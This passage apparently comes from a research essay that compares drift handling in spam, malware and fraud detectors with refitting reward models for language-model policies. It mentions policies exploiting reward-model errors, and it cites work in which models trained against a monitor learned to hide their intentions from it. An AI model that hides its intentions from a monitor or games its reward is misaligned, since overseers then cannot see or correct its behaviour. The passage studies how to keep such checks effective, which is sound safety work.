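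The history of spam filtering gives no evidence on whether a refitted reward model can keep guiding a policy towards better answers, because filters aren't meant to improve spam. A filter does its job if the share of spam it lets through stays level for ten years. If a policy's quality stayed level over ten refits, it would pass the round-to-round test, but the developer would have paid for ten rounds of labels without any improvement.

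### Which lessons carry over

The advice to test a classifier on later data applies well to reward models. Kantchelian and colleagues split their malware data at mid-April, with 60,000 malicious programs in each period, and concluded that tests should respect the order in which examples appeared. A random split hides the effect of drift because the detector trains on some of the later malware. Random held-out pairs can hide the same problem in a reward model. Bai and colleagues' reward model was less accurate on pairs from trained policies than on pairs from the starting model, so developers should report accuracy separately for each round.

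Keeping old examples also makes sense in both fields, because spammers and restarted policies can both return to old exploits. Developers who keep many old labels could try Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' method of training separate models on old and recent labels, though the fraud results alone can't show that it would help reward models.

Sethi and Kantardzic recommend keeping future attacks detectable, even if this makes evasion slightly easier. For reward models, this is a reason to leave at least one good check out of the reward. When Baker and colleagues added their monitor to the reward, models could learn to hide their intentions from it. A check that isn't used in training doesn't reward the policy for hiding from it, though it can still miss errors that the reward model also misses.

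The update schedules that worked for spam and fraud detection don't apply to reward models. One learned spam filter remained usable for months without updates, and weekly updates worked as well as daily ones for card fraud, but few people may have been adapting to either detector. A policy can adapt to its reward model within hours. The amount of policy training since the last refit is therefore a better guide to when a reward model needs new labels than the number of days.

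Retraining on a detector's own labels is also riskier for reward models. Chinavle and colleagues' spam-blog classifiers could correct one another because they used different features. Reward models often share errors, and optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that all of them overrate. Their agreement then looks like a reason not to update the reward model, even though this is when new human labels are most needed.
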